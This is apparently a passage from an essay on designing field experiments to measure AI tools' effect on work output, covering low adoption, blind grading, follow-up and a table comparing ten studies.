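People who are given access to an AI tool may not use it. In a field experiment that *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* cites, only 44% of developers had adopted an AI coding tool 29 weeks after receiving access. If nobody in the control group used the tool, the difference between the groups would be 44% of the tool's effect on its users, and the experiment would need about five times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone given access used the tool.

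The control group may also find AI elsewhere. Anthropic gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access were only 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for each of three tasks: cleaning data, analysing it and checking the results. They started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. If access raises use by 10 points, its average effect is about a tenth of the effect on the people it persuades to use AI, so detecting it takes about a hundred times as many participants. The company should therefore record who uses the tool, and choose a task for which most analysts will want the tool and the control offices have no substitute.

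The researchers would list the reports before assigning the offices, so that nobody could leave out the awkward ones. They would keep track of every analyst and every report, including unfinished ones. They would also grade several reports from each analyst before the trial to see how good that analyst's work was to begin with.

Experts would then grade a random sample of reports without knowing which analysts had AI. They would have the underlying sales figures and perhaps an hour for each report, so they could check whether the analyst had noticed the late delivery. They would score the prose separately, and they would also grade some old reports to detect any change in their own standards. Grading three reports from each analyst would take 1,200 hours, which is expensive but would cost much less than running a study that can't answer the question.

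Managers would record the time they spent reading, asking questions and making corrections. After six months, the researchers would check how decisions based on the reports had turned out. They would also grade another sample, because analysts may be using the AI differently by then. These steps would measure how the work of continuing producers changes. Testing whether AI brings in weaker producers would require data from whole markets.

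The table shows which of these parts the main studies have.

| Study | Random access | Same people and tasks | Blind expert grading of hidden features | Recipients' time | Follow-up for months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang, writing | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, illustrators | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
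| Autor and colleagues, patent lawyers | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Borg and colleagues, later changes to code | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues, Cursor | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| He and colleagues, doubled pull requests | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Chen and Stratton, 718 firms | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR, second developer study | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
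| Anthropic, social scientists | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |

The studies marked "Partly" fall short in different ways. Noy and Zhang's graders were experts but mostly judged what a quick reading reveals. Almost a third of the patent lawyers did not complete every part. Borg and colleagues randomised who received the code but not who used AI to write it, and a program scored the code's quality. Other studies followed the same projects, developers or firms over time, but the tasks changed.

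None of the ten has all five parts. The patent trial comes closest, and what it lacks would be fairly easy to add. A supervising lawyer could revise each draft to the standard needed for filing, without knowing who had used AI, while someone timed the work.
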